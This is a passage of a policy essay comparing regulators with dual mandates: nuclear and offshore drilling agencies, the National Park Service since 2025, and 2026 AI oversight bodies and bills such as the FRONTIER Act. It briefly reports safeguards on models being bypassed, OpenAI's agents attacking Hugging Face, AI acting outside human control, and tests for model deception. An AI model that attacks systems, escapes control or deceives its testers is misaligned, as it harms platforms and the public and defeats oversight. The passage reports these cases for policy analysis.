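| Head of the safety body | Five commissioners outside any department | A director under the same assistant secretary as the leasing bureau | Five commissioners appointed with parliament's consent |
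| What the government later reversed | White House reviews the NRC's rules, and the Energy Department approves some reactors | Leasing and safety merged in 2026 | METI took over the limit on reactor lifetimes under a 2023 law |

Splitting an agency changes career incentives slowly, because the new regulator needs people who understand the industry and usually gets them from the old agency. Over time, a separate regulator can promote people for good inspections instead of for new projects. Japan tried to speed this up by barring the new authority's staff from returning to METI, but METI veterans who stayed could still reach its top staff positions.

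Splitting the agency also means that inspectors no longer compete with promotional programs for money inside one agency, though they still depend on whoever sets their budget. The NRC gets most of its money from fees paid by the companies it regulates. Trump capped those fees when a review runs late, which gave the NRC a financial reason to hurry even though its founding law includes no duty to promote nuclear power.

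The most important change may be whom the regulator's head answers to. After 1974, no official responsible for promoting nuclear power could overrule the NRC's commissioners on safety. In offshore drilling, one assistant secretary still oversaw both leasing and safety, so the split only moved the conflict up to that official. If the president can fire a regulator's commissioners and review its rules, he can reunite the two purposes even where Congress separated them.

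Separation also has drawbacks. The congressional staff who advised against splitting the AEC in the 1950s were right to worry about expertise, since both the American offshore bureaus and Japan's nuclear authority struggled to find enough experts. Two bodies also need more managers and more meetings to coordinate their work. If a separate regulator's reviews become too slow, as critics say of the NRC and the Japanese authority, politicians may add promotion back to its mandate or send applicants to a friendlier agency.

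The legal form of a split affects how easily a government can reverse it. Salazar divided MMS by order, so Burgum could merge the two bureaus on his own authority. A president would need an act of Congress to fold the NRC into the Energy Department.

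## Detecting drift when the law has not changed: the parks since 2025

Congress has not amended the Organic Act since Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, and the National Park Service's *Management Policies* (2006) still put conservation first when it conflicts with use. But Interior Secretary Doug Burgum has changed who may close a trail and what many Park Service employees work on, and he has asked Congress to change how the Service spends its money. Critics think he is abandoning the Service's mission, while he says the changes will serve the public better.

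The Act gives the Service a lot of discretion, so a single decision rarely shows drift. For example, the Service allowed jeeps in Salt Creek in 1995 and banned them in 2004, but by then it had new measurements of the damage. A run of decisions on similar cases is better evidence if they move in one direction and stay there without new facts to explain the move. If a hundred superintendents each leave a worn trail open for one more season, a judge may find each decision lawful even though the park system as a whole has drifted.

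Since a shift that Congress orders isn't drift, the money Congress votes is evidence too, along with the laws it passes.

### Who may close a trail

Burgum issued Order 3426, "Ensuring National Parks Are Open and Accessible", on April 3, 2025. The Service's director and the department's Assistant Secretary for Fish and Wildlife and Parks must now review any closure before a park carries it out, as Repanshek (2025) reported in *Interior Secretary Orders National Parks To Be Open And Accessible*. They must also review shorter hours or seasons and any cut to visitor services, including trails and campgrounds. Parks used to make these decisions themselves, according to Advnture's *National Parks ordered to remain open despite drastic staff shortages*.

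E&E News' *Burgum to national parks* reports that Burgum pointed to record numbers of visitors and promised proper staffing. The Service told Advnture that the order was a way to coordinate closely with Service leadership. Such a review could stop a park from closing a campground that it could keep open by moving staff.

Kristen Brengel of the National Parks Conservation Association argued that the order would probably violate the Organic Act if a superintendent had to wait for a political appointee before protecting a park. A violation would be hard to prove from the order alone, because it requires a review but doesn't forbid closures. A court would probably want evidence of harm during the wait.

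The order is better evidence of drift than of illegality, because it requires review for closures but not for decisions to keep areas open. A superintendent who wants to close an eroding trail, for example, needs two senior officials to review the decision. Some superintendents will probably stop proposing closures, and nobody will have a record of the ones they would have proposed.

### Counting the staff

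The best-known figure for staff losses comes from an advocacy group, the National Parks Conservation Association. Its *Staffing Crisis at National Parks Reaches Breaking Point* (2025) used the Interior Department's workforce database to calculate that the Service lost 24 percent of its permanent staff between January and July 2025. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *Park Service Saw Major Job Losses in the Last Year* reports another analysis of federal workforce data, which found a loss of 2,750 employees, or 15 percent, in the first 11 months of Trump's second term. Both could be right if the second figure includes temporary staff. The department told Deseret News (2025) that its policy was not to comment on personnel.

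The Service expected to have 13 percent fewer full-time equivalents (a measure of staff time) in fiscal 2026 than in 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *National Park Service* (2026) explains that this is partly because the Interior Department is moving functions such as human resources and wildland fire management into central offices. Some of the employees the Service no longer counts may therefore still be doing the same work.

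Losing staff isn't in itself drift towards promotion, because it hurts visitors too. In spring 2025 Pinnacles National Park in California canceled all its summer ranger programs, and a fossil site in Colorado closed two days a week. Which work the Service drops when it can't do everything matters more. In *Interior Department Planning More Changes To National Park Service Staffing*, Repanshek (2026) reported that Burgum told employees in April 2026 about a plan to improve service to the public, and that officials intended to move more employees into "visitor-facing roles". The Coalition to Protect America's National Parks argues in *Protecting America’s National Parks and Public Lands* (2026) that Order 3426 had already pushed the remaining staff towards visitors at the expense of natural and cultural resources. Staff numbers for each type of work, unlike a total, could show whether this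 is true.

### What the 2027 budget asked for

The Interior Department's *National Park Service* (2026), its budget request for fiscal 2027, does divide the money for running the parks by type of work:

| Type of work | 2026, enacted ($ million) | 2027, requested ($ million) | Change | Share of total, 2026 | Share of total, 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resource stewardship | 399 | 185 | −54% | 15% | 9% |
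| Visitor services | 278 | 226 | −19% | 10% | 11% |
| Park protection | 426 | 562 | +32% | 16% | 28% |
| Maintenance | 945 | 579 | −39% | 35% | 29% |
| Support | 652 | 420 | −36% | 24% | 21% |
| Total | 2,700 | 1,971 | −27% | | |

The department said the request would keep parks "open, accessible, and safe" and find savings outside the Service's core mission. But resource stewardship, which includes looking after wildlife and landscapes, is part of that mission and would take the largest proportional cut. The National Parks Conservation Association (2026) called a cut of this size to the Service catastrophic.

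Whether these figures show a move away from conservation depends on how one counts park protection, which covers law enforcement, health and safety. The department says this work helps keep resources unimpaired. Restraint's share falls from 15 to 9 percent if it includes only resource stewardship, but rises from 31 to 38 percent if it also includes park protection. Neither count is quite right, because rangers catch poachers and also help lost hikers.

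The table also leaves out entrance and recreation fees, which the department expected to bring in $666 million in 2027. By law, at least 80 percent of the fees must go to improving visitor services and the visitor experience at the parks that collect them. That would be about $533 million, more than twice the visitor services line.

The department also asked for $10 billion for construction and beautification in and around Washington, DC, more than four times its request for the Service's regular annual funding. This spending has little to do with the balance between conservation and enjoyment in Yellowstone, and an indicator with only those two categories could hide it.

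A budget request isn't drift, because Congress can refuse it. KSL's *Congress rejects Trump's $1B cut to National Park Service* reports that Congress did so for 2026. Congress kept funding for park operations roughly level that year and gave resource stewardship 11 percent more than in 2025. In June 2026, a House committee approved 46 percent more for 2027 than the administration wanted. So if the Service does less conservation work anyway, it can't easily say that Congress ordered the change.

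Congress does require the Service to give the committees that fund it regular briefings on park operations, including staffing and visitor data for each park, and in 2026 the House committee reminded it to comply. But Congress would learn little from visitor data about the condition of the wildlife or the historic buildings. In the multitask model, this gives the Service another reason to favor visitors.

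### Reservations and hunting rules

In recent years several crowded parks made visitors reserve a time to enter, or a place for their car, in the busy season. The aim was to stagger arrivals and reduce pressure on the parks' resources (Richards, 2026, *NPS drops reservation system at Yosemite, Arches and Glacier*). The Service dropped the requirement at Yosemite, Arches and Glacier on February 18, 2026, and Mount Rainier announced a week later that it would not use timed entry that year.

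Yosemite's superintendent said the park's data showed that requiring reservations all season was "not the most effective approach" for 2026, according to NTD's *3 National Parks Drop Reservation Requirements for 2026* (2026). According to the National Park Service's *Glacier National Park Remind Visitors About 2026 Shuttle System* (2026), Glacier replaced its vehicle reservations with a reservation-only shuttle and a three-hour parking limit at Logan Pass. Glacier's change looks like ordinary discretion, since managers exchanged one limit for others. Arches is a better candidate for drift. It lifted its entry reservation requirement, and the National Park Service's *Arches National Park Lifts Entry Reservation Requirement for 2026* (2026) warned visitors of possible lines and limited parking and encouraged them to arrive early.

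Four parks reached the same conclusion within eight days, which suggests a decision from above, though they faced similar crowds and all had to plan for the same summer. The Service promised to monitor traffic and congestion. That promise would have been easier to keep if each park had announced in advance how much crowding would bring reservations back.

In May the Service also removed hunting closures and restrictions in several parks. It called them unnecessary and said the change would remove duplicate state and federal requirements (National Park Service, 2026). Deleting a park's rule may change nothing for the animals if the state already has the same rule, so a count of deleted rules can't show how much protection the parks lost.

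### The reorganization and the strategic plan

In September 2026 the news outlet NOTUS reported on draft plans to divide the parks into "hubs", which would set priorities, and "spokes", which would carry them out. Their stated aims were greater efficiency and better supervision. The drafts suggested the department would probably avoid layoffs in the short term but might make them later, according to Raw Story's *Chaos looms as Trump’s ‘very hush-hush’ plans for national parks leak* (2026). Former superintendents had already written to Burgum about their "grave concerns" over rumors of such a change, in a letter published by the Coalition to Protect America's National Parks (2026).

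This plan could cause drift in either direction. The head of a hub might resist pressure from local businesses better than a park's own superintendent, or might know too little about a small park to notice damage there.

The Interior Department's *Strategic Plan for Fiscal Years 2026-2030* (2026), released on November 10, covers all of the department's agencies. The department plans to "decrease the size of the federal estate" by selling land to states, tribes and local governments. *Trump administration’s four-year plan to shrink public land* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that the department wants to save taxpayers money and concentrate on "nationally significant federal lands". The plan doesn't identify the land for sale, but by this reasoning the national parks should be among the last places sold.

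In *Interior's New Strategic Plan*, written for the advocacy group Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility, Whitehouse and Rosenthal (2026) object that the plan sets no limit on the acreage for sale and promises faster environmental reviews without a clear way for the public to comment. They also want measurable goals for habitat and species recovery. That request is sensible even if one supports the sales, because a department that measures only permits and production will have little to report about conservation.

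The department released a draft for public comment in June 2025. According to *Trump Admin Will Offload Federal Public Lands, Interior Says* (Planas and D'Angelo, 2026), the department had already removed language about reducing federal land that appeared in an earlier leaked version. People who read only the public draft therefore had little reason to comment on land sales.

### What lawsuits can show

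Lawsuits are a poor guide to drift because a court usually decides whether one action was lawful. In 2025, for example, a judge blocked the firing of about 1,000 probationary Park Service workers because the Office of Personnel Management had no authority to order it. The ruling didn't address the balance between conservation and enjoyment.

A lawsuit can still make useful records public. In the case over history exhibits, the government gave the judge a list of at least 50 signs and other items it had removed, according to Law360's *Feds Turn Over List Of Exhibits Pulled From National Parks*. Outsiders can look for a pattern in such a list, which they can't do with a few examples in the news. Court filings in October 2025 revealed a plan to cut at least 272 of roughly 1,100 positions at regional and other support offices (Richards, 2025, *NPS layoff plans slash regional staff*).

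A newer case is closer to the old conflict. In October 2026, several groups sued to stop the Service from leasing 150 acres of Virgin Islands National Park to a private resort developer. The 1916 Act allowed leases for visitor accommodation, so the groups can't win just by showing that the Service is promoting tourism.

### Figures an agency could publish

Outsiders have had to piece much of this together from leaks, court filings and advocates' analyses. Any agency with two purposes could make drift easier to see by publishing a few figures every year:

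| Figure | Drift towards promotion | Drift towards restraint | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of staff and money on each purpose | The share for restraint keeps falling | The share for promotion keeps falling | Some work serves both purposes, and a reorganization can move people without changing what they do |
| Rates of refusal and of conditions imposed | The agency refuses less, or asks for less, in similar cases | It refuses more, or asks for more, without new evidence of harm | People stop making requests they expect to lose, and some conditions only duplicate other rules |
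| Staff findings that managers overrule | Managers mostly overrule findings of harm | Managers mostly overrule findings that a use is safe | Staff may stop writing findings that they expect managers to reject |
| Waivers of the agency's rules | Waivers of protective rules become routine | The agency refuses even trivial waivers | One waiver may cover a picnic and another a highway |
| Time allowed per review | Deadlines shrink although cases are no simpler | Reviews grow longer without finding more problems | Better tools can speed up a careful review, and the agency may choose when the clock starts |
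| Movement of staff to and from industry | More senior staff come from the industry or leave for it | The agency stops hiring anyone with industry experience | People from the industry may have expertise that the agency needs |

The Park Service could count overruled findings with little extra work, because superintendents already have to keep on file the scientific advice they reject. It could also compare how long officials take to review a closure under Order 3426 with how long they take to approve a new use, since an average for all reviews would hide any difference between the two.

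A record of waivers should note who issued them. The National Parks Conservation Association backed a lawsuit over waivers of environmental protections for border works at Big Bend National Park in Texas. In November 2026 the Supreme Court allowed construction of a border wall there, according to *Coalition To Protect America's National Parks Responds To Secretary Burgum's Plan* (2026). Federal law lets the Secretary of Homeland Security waive other laws to build border barriers, so these waivers are weak evidence of how the Park Service itself weighs its purposes.

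Industry experience is also hard to interpret. Trump nominated Scott Socha, a hospitality executive, to lead the Service but withdrew the nomination in April 2026, as Brown (2026) reported in *White House withdraws hospitality executive as nominee to lead National Park Service*. The nomination would count as a warning sign in the table, but the National Parks Conservation Association had hoped his years of working with the Service would make him a strong leader, according to Mother Jones' *Trump’s Actions Threaten the Integrity of Our National Parks, Critics Say* (2026).

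Refusal rates can mislead even when an agency reports them honestly. Suppose an agency receives 100 requests and refuses 20. The next year, the people behind 15 of the refused requests don't bother to apply again, so the agency receives 85 and refuses 5. Its refusal rate has fallen from 20 percent to about 6, although its standard is the same.

An agency can check whether its standard has moved by having current staff decide a random sample of old cases again, without telling them the original outcomes. If they approve requests that their predecessors refused on the same facts, the standard has probably moved. Staff should also note any case in which newer science changed their answer, since changing a decision because of new evidence is a proper use of discretion.

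## What AI bodies and bills are told to promote and restrain

Governments already have bodies that test or supervise frontier AI, and most are part of a ministry that also promotes it. None of the four below has a clear rule for whether promotion or oversight takes priority when they conflict.

| Body | What it promotes | What it restrains | Ranking | Answers to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | American AI, including against foreign rules | Nothing directly; it tests models by agreement | None | Commerce Secretary |
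| EU AI Office | Use of trustworthy AI, and European competitiveness | General-purpose models, with fines and withdrawal available | None, but the law requires "a high level of protection" | European Commission |
| UK AI Security Institute | Nothing itself, though its ministry promotes growth | Nothing directly; it tests models by agreement | None | Technology Secretary |
| South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT | AI research, industry and national competitiveness | The largest models and high-impact uses, with small fines | None | President |

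The American center, known as CAISI, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology in the Commerce Department. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025. Congress has never formally authorized it, FedScoop reports, so Lutnick's announcement is the closest thing it has to a charter. Lutnick wanted CAISI to "evaluate and enhance" American innovation in AI. It tests models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, but it is also supposed to guard American companies against burdensome foreign regulation.

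CAISI depends on companies' cooperation. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the administration replaced its first choice for CAISI director because he had once worked for Anthropic, and that the next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. Few people outside the leading labs have worked on their most capable models, so a rule against hiring from the labs would leave CAISI with few experts to choose from.

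In June the House Science Committee advanced a bill to put the center into law, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports. An amendment from the House Science Committee (2026) would rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, which includes both purposes without ranking them. A separate draft bill that month would have authorized $100 million a year for three years. The center's guidelines and standards would have stayed voluntary under that draft, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. A statute would make CAISI harder to abolish, but CAISI couldn't stop a release unless Congress also gave it that power.

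The EU's AI Office has much more authority. The European Commission created it by a decision in January 2024, and it supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. If a model poses a serious risk to the whole market, the Commission can make the company restrict or withdraw it. From August 2026, the Commission can also fine the company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

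But the 2024 decision also directs the AI Office to support faster development and use of trustworthy AI and to help make Europe more competitive. Article 1 of the Act similarly aims to promote the uptake of AI and support innovation while ensuring a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. Like "unimpaired" in the Organic Act, "high" seems to put protection first, but someone still has to decide how much protection is enough. The AI Office also belongs to the Commission department that funds European AI research and computing centers, so the same senior officials oversee both promotion and regulation, much as one assistant secretary oversaw both offshore drilling bureaus after 2011.

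Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023 to find out what new models can do. According to its founding paper, the institute is not a regulator, but its findings can still embarrass a company. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, recounts that the institute received OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before launch, found a general way around the model's safeguards and published the result. The conflict of purposes arises in the institute's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which is supposed to use technology to help the economy grow. On the day in February 2025 when the department renamed the institute the AI Security Institute, it also announced a partnership with Anthropic, whose models the institute tests, to explore the use of AI in public services.

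South Korea put promotion and restraint into one law, the AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026 and doesn't rank the two purposes. Every three years the science ministry must draw up a plan for developing AI and strengthening the country's competitiveness. The ministry also supports research, training data and data centers. The same ministry enforces the safety rules, which require developers of the largest models to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the ministry has promised a grace period of at least a year before it fines anyone. In the EU, a company with $10 billion in annual turnover could be fined up to $300 million. A company would have little financial reason to worry about breaking the Korean safety rules.

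### What the US did without a regulator

In the spring of 2026 Anthropic decided that Mythos, its most capable model, was too dangerous for general release. The model's hacking abilities alarmed officials, and the White House drafted an executive order on voluntary reviews of such models. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Abandons FDA for AI Proposal* reports that the drafters added a ban on mandatory licensing, but David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on technology, still feared a drift towards restraint in which the reviews might one day become mandatory. Trump called off the draft in May. A commentary in Lawfare pointed out that the draft was about as modest as a federal measure on frontier AI could be, so its opponents were objecting to the government having "any settled role at all".

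On June 2, Trump signed an order that created a voluntary framework and ruled out mandatory licensing before release, according to Mills's *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (2026). The order also gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and others 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities, as Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) explains. Officials at those agencies would also decide which models the framework covered.

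The same month, the Commerce Department imposed a different kind of license requirement by sending Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs an export license for a particular product. The letter covered the Mythos and Fable models and came after researchers found that users could get around the models' safeguards. Under US export rules, letting a foreign citizen use controlled technology can count as an export even inside the United States. That is probably why Anthropic temporarily disabled both models, since it would have had trouble checking every user's nationality.

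Anthropic then spent two and a half weeks negotiating with officials who had no established procedure, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). To avoid the same treatment, OpenAI agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted. It released the model publicly in July after more talks and testing with the Commerce Department. OpenAI also made significant changes at the government's request, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal. Both companies called the government's moves excessive for the safety problems officials had identified.

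Outsiders can't easily judge that complaint, because the government never published a threshold for an unacceptable model. The export-control statute requires officials to consider the effect on the American economy, so it contains a weak form of both purposes. But it exempts most export decisions from the usual requirements for public comment and review by a judge. A judge asked to review the June decisions would have had much less to compare them with than Kimball and Sullivan, who could check the Park Service's decisions against its manual and its measurements.

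The interventions complicate the argument that the absence of a regulator protects innovation. An administration that had promised to stay out of AI companies' way still restricted two leading labs within weeks. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) called the result a "shadow AI policy" because officials shaped the industry case by case without spelling out rules. Some of the companies then began asking for rules.

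### A FINRA for AI

On July 14, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body for frontier AI. Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which is a self-regulatory organization: an industry pays for it, and it sets and enforces that industry's rules under a government agency's supervision. The plan would work in stages:

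1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks and updates them regularly. Any model that scores above a threshold counts as "Frontier-class", including foreign and open models.
2. At first, labs voluntarily submit these models up to 30 days before release. The body tests them for dangers such as help with hacking or biological weapons, and for signs of deception.
3. Once the tests have proved reliable, a frontier model has to pass them before anyone can deploy it in the United States.
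4. If the danger becomes serious enough, the body can coordinate a slowdown among the labs.

Hassabis wants this body to support innovation and encourage responsible behavior. He doesn't rank the two, but he limits what the body could restrain by exempting models below the frontier. The slowdown, the most ambitious part, would probably need a government-supervised body to arrange it, because competing companies that agree among themselves to hold back products may break antitrust law.

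FINRA makes and enforces rules for American brokers, licenses them and watches markets for manipulation. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains that members' fees pay for this work. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises FINRA, whose main job is to protect investors. But when the SEC reviews FINRA's rules, it must also consider efficiency, competition and the raising of capital, which gives the SEC a mild promotion duty.

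Critics think the fees make FINRA too gentle. SLCG Economic Consulting found that in the first year FINRA could label high-risk brokerages "restricted", it labeled none, although at least 13 seemed to qualify. SLCG, which advises lawyers in securities cases, relied on public records, so it may have missed good reasons for not restricting some of them. Brad Bennett's criticism is harder to dismiss because he used to head enforcement at FINRA. Kahn cites him as saying that its fines were so low that some large brokerages would rather pay one occasionally than spend what it takes to comply.

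The funding problem would probably be worse for AI. FINRA has about 3,000 member firms, and most brokers that deal with the public have to join, so an unhappy firm can't do much damage by leaving. Hassabis's body would depend on a few labs, which could leave during the voluntary stage. If five labs paid equal shares, losing one would cut the budget by a fifth. A compulsory fee set by law would remove that threat, though not the industry's influence over how the body defines a safe model. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, compare industry funding with companies paying for their own credit ratings, which damaged public trust in 2008.

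Industry money could cover the enormous computing power the body would need and the salaries of people who could earn far more at a lab. Congress may not pay for either. The plan drew support from people who rarely agree. Microsoft's Satya Nadella backed it, and Sacks thought it better than having the government regulate frontier AI directly. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who now directs a safety nonprofit, understood the practical case for a voluntary start but wanted a precise timetable for making the tests compulsory. He also wanted independent audits of whether labs met the standards.

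Hassabis's condition that the tests first prove "effective and robust" has no deadline. Someone has to decide when the tests have met it, and a lab that expects to fail them has a reason to say they need more work.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a similar plan for a body that would report to the SEC. As of July the White House was reviewing it, and neither its funding nor its tests were settled. Officials hoped it would appeal to banks worried about cyberattacks and to AI companies tired of improvised decisions. By September, Gadinis described the Treasury's version as reporting to a Treasury official, which would put it closer to the president than FINRA is. The administration also circulated a draft executive order to create such a body, but the order stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

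Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers a federal agency like the FAA that could block models from its first day. That would avoid the long voluntary stage but wouldn't by itself solve the problem of expertise. The FAA can ground an airliner, yet it still had to rely on Boeing's employees to check the 737 MAX.

### The FRONTIER Act

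The most detailed proposal in Congress is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Its duties grow with the size of the company:

| Developer | Who counts | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report on each new model and tell the government about serious safety incidents |
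| Large | Also has over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework, with an independent audit every year |
| Very large | Also has over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Hire a licensed verifier to assess whether it controls catastrophic risks well enough |

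A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with certain weapons, a serious crime or cyberattack committed without real human oversight, or a model that escapes control.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets a test for acceptable risk but doesn't rank promotion and restraint. A company passes if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. This test is clearer than the Park Service's "unimpaired" standard, but it could be weak. Suppose a model would bring $100 billion in benefits and has a 1 percent chance of causing $2 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $20 billion, so the model passes. A $2 billion safeguard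 that cut the chance of disaster to 0.1 percent would reduce the expected damage to $2 billion and raise the net benefit from $80 billion to $96 billion. The safeguard is worth buying, but the test doesn't require it because the benefits already outweigh the risk.

A better test would also cover whether a further safeguard is worth its cost. Even then, someone would have to estimate the chance of an event that has never happened, and benefits are easier to predict than disasters. The definition also doesn't limit which benefits count, so a verifier could presumably include commercial gains. The bill therefore makes promotion part of the safety test, although it doesn't expressly require the regulator to promote AI.

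The bill also makes coverage easier to shrink than to expand. The regulator may raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but has no matching power to lower them. Raising the computing threshold makes sense if ordinary models come to use 10²⁶ operations. But if better methods let a smaller model cause the same harm, Congress would have to change the law to cover it.

The regulator would be a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, appointed by the Commerce Secretary. The department's founding statute makes it responsible for fostering and promoting American commerce, so the Secretary who chooses the safety official must also promote commerce. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the bill creates this position in a single line of its definitions. That line provides no staff, budget or fixed term,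 yet the official would have 180 days to write several sets of rules. Trahan's November revision would put an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department, which would presumably give the work a firmer institutional basis, but the department would still have a duty to promote commerce.

Verifiers would have some protection from the companies that hire them. They would have to disclose their funding and show their independence from the AI industry. They could lose their licenses if models they assessed turned out to have unacceptable risks, unless they had identified the problem and the company ignored their advice. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) adds that Congress's auditors would report on verifiers' independence every year. The bill still lets the company choose its verifier, so a lenient one could attract more business until something went wrong.

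A verifier who finds an imminent catastrophic risk has 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary, who may suspend or restrict the model. A provisional order lasts 45 days and a final order lasts 90. The Secretary can renew a final order only after making a new finding. The company can demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to court. Breaking an order could cost a company up to $10 million per violation per day.

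These rules would have given Anthropic a much clearer way to challenge a restriction than it had in June. They also make release the default. Under this bill, a lab can release a model unless the Commerce Secretary finds an imminent catastrophe, whereas a park superintendent has to record a finding of no impairment before approving a new use. Federal officials could restrict a model over such a catastrophe only through an order under the bill. A future administration might still try export controls by arguing that its concern was foreign access rather than imminent catastrophe.

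LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House referred the bill to its energy and science committees on July 23. In August, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and cosponsor, pressed for a committee vote in September. He also wanted to add rules on containing models after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026).

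### Other proposals in Congress

Senators have suggested stronger restraint and different kinds of regulator. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, wants an office that could block a model's release. Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, wants to pause development until a new cabinet-level agency is in place. On September 3, he and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced legislation for a new regulator. They cited recent incidents of AI acting outside human control, according to SmarterX, an AI training company.

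The Sanders plan would begin with restraint, because companies would have to wait for the agency. After the pause, the agency would still need a rule for deciding which models to allow. The pause could also give the agency's staff a reason to work slowly if they expected to be blamed for the first accident but not for the delay.

The American AI Security Act, introduced on September 18, would add mandatory requirements where Trump's June order relied on voluntary ones. The SAFE AI Act is an outline, and Maria Cantwell, a Democratic senator from Washington State, has published her own framework. None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026.

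### Should there be a regulator at all?

Trump has given different answers on AI controls. In July, after the attack by OpenAI's agents, he said "We're looking at controls" but warned against restricting American companies so much that they fell behind China (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Reveals If He's Looking at AI Controls*). On September 14 he posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, the third time in three days that he had pushed back against calls for AI safety regulation (Scribner, 2026, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*).

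A president can act faster than a committee, and Trump's administration restrained two labs in June. But if the president set the balance between promotion and restraint, it would depend on one person's views at the time and change with every election. Nobody could detect drift either, because there would be no stated policy to compare decisions against.

Others accept a federal law but disagree about whether it should replace state rules. California, for example, already requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. Londono (2026) responded to Cantwell's framework in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He thinks a federal framework could help consumers and companies, but only if it replaces the costly and confusing patchwork of state rules.

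Safety groups, by contrast, object to federal limits on state AI laws. The June draft bill that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have blocked state laws regulating the development of AI models for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), who called this a "generational mistake" because it would turn the minimum level of protection into a maximum. The Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but also opposed overriding the states. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* describes the July bill as an improvement but still objects to its limits on state law and its lack of a whistleblower channel.

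The July bill overrides less state law than the June draft. It would stop states from imposing new transparency, auditing or incident-reporting duties on developers for catastrophic risk, but they could still regulate how people use AI and protect children. If Congress overrides the states and the federal regulator then drifts into being too friendly to the industry, nobody else can fill the gap. If Congress leaves every state free to act, one large state could set the rules for the whole country, a drift towards restraint that Congress never chose. An expiry date on the override, which the June draft had, would at least force Congress to look at the regulator's record before renewing the override.

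Some critics worry more about having no regulator. *What the Headlines Get Wrong About Trump's AI Plan*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, objects that the administration's approach leaves general-purpose models to industry standards, which a few chief executives could abandon whenever they liked.

Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, distrusts both company promises and a federal agency. He argues that after a June 2026 Supreme Court ruling on the president's power to fire officials, nearly any new regulator would answer to the White House. He would rather have an independent board write safety standards and auditors check that labs follow them, as they do with company accounts. The accounting profession set up an international standards committee in 1973 and ran it much like a club for decades. It became independent of the industry in 2001, with full-time members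 who gave up their ties to firms. By his own account, though, that happened because the SEC had refused to recognize the committee's rules, so his alternative to a government regulator also depended at the start on one that was willing to refuse the industry.

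## Which devices carry over to frontier AI

Most American proposals for an AI regulator borrow from an older regulator, such as FINRA or the FAA. How well a borrowed device works depends on how similar the two jobs are. Supervising frontier AI differs from running parks in several ways that matter for a dual mandate, though some of these differences are smaller than they look.

### How the job differs from running parks

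Visitors enjoy the same parks that the Park Service conserves. If the Service lets anyone damage a geyser, the people who come to see it lose out, so even an official who cares only about visitors has a reason to protect it. But the gains and harms of AI can fall on different people. A lab earns money from a model and its customers save time, while the victims of a weapon that the model helped to build may never have used the model.

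Still, park users don't all want the same thing. Snowmobilers enjoyed Yellowstone while other visitors put up with the noise and kiosk staff breathed benzene. A single AI ability can also bring both benefit and harm, since a model that finds software flaws helps the people who fix them and the people who exploit them. According to Gadinis, Anthropic dealt with this in April by giving only a small group of defensive cybersecurity partners access to its most capable model.

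The Park Service also controls the land it protects, so it can close a road or put microphones beside it. An AI regulator would oversee models that belong to private companies and run on computers the regulator doesn't control. Nguyen and colleagues, in their plan for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, point out that outside testers get access only when a company agrees, under a non-disclosure agreement and one release at a time. A tester who wants to see the next model therefore has a reason to be lenient with the current one. Most of the people who know how to test these models work in the industry.

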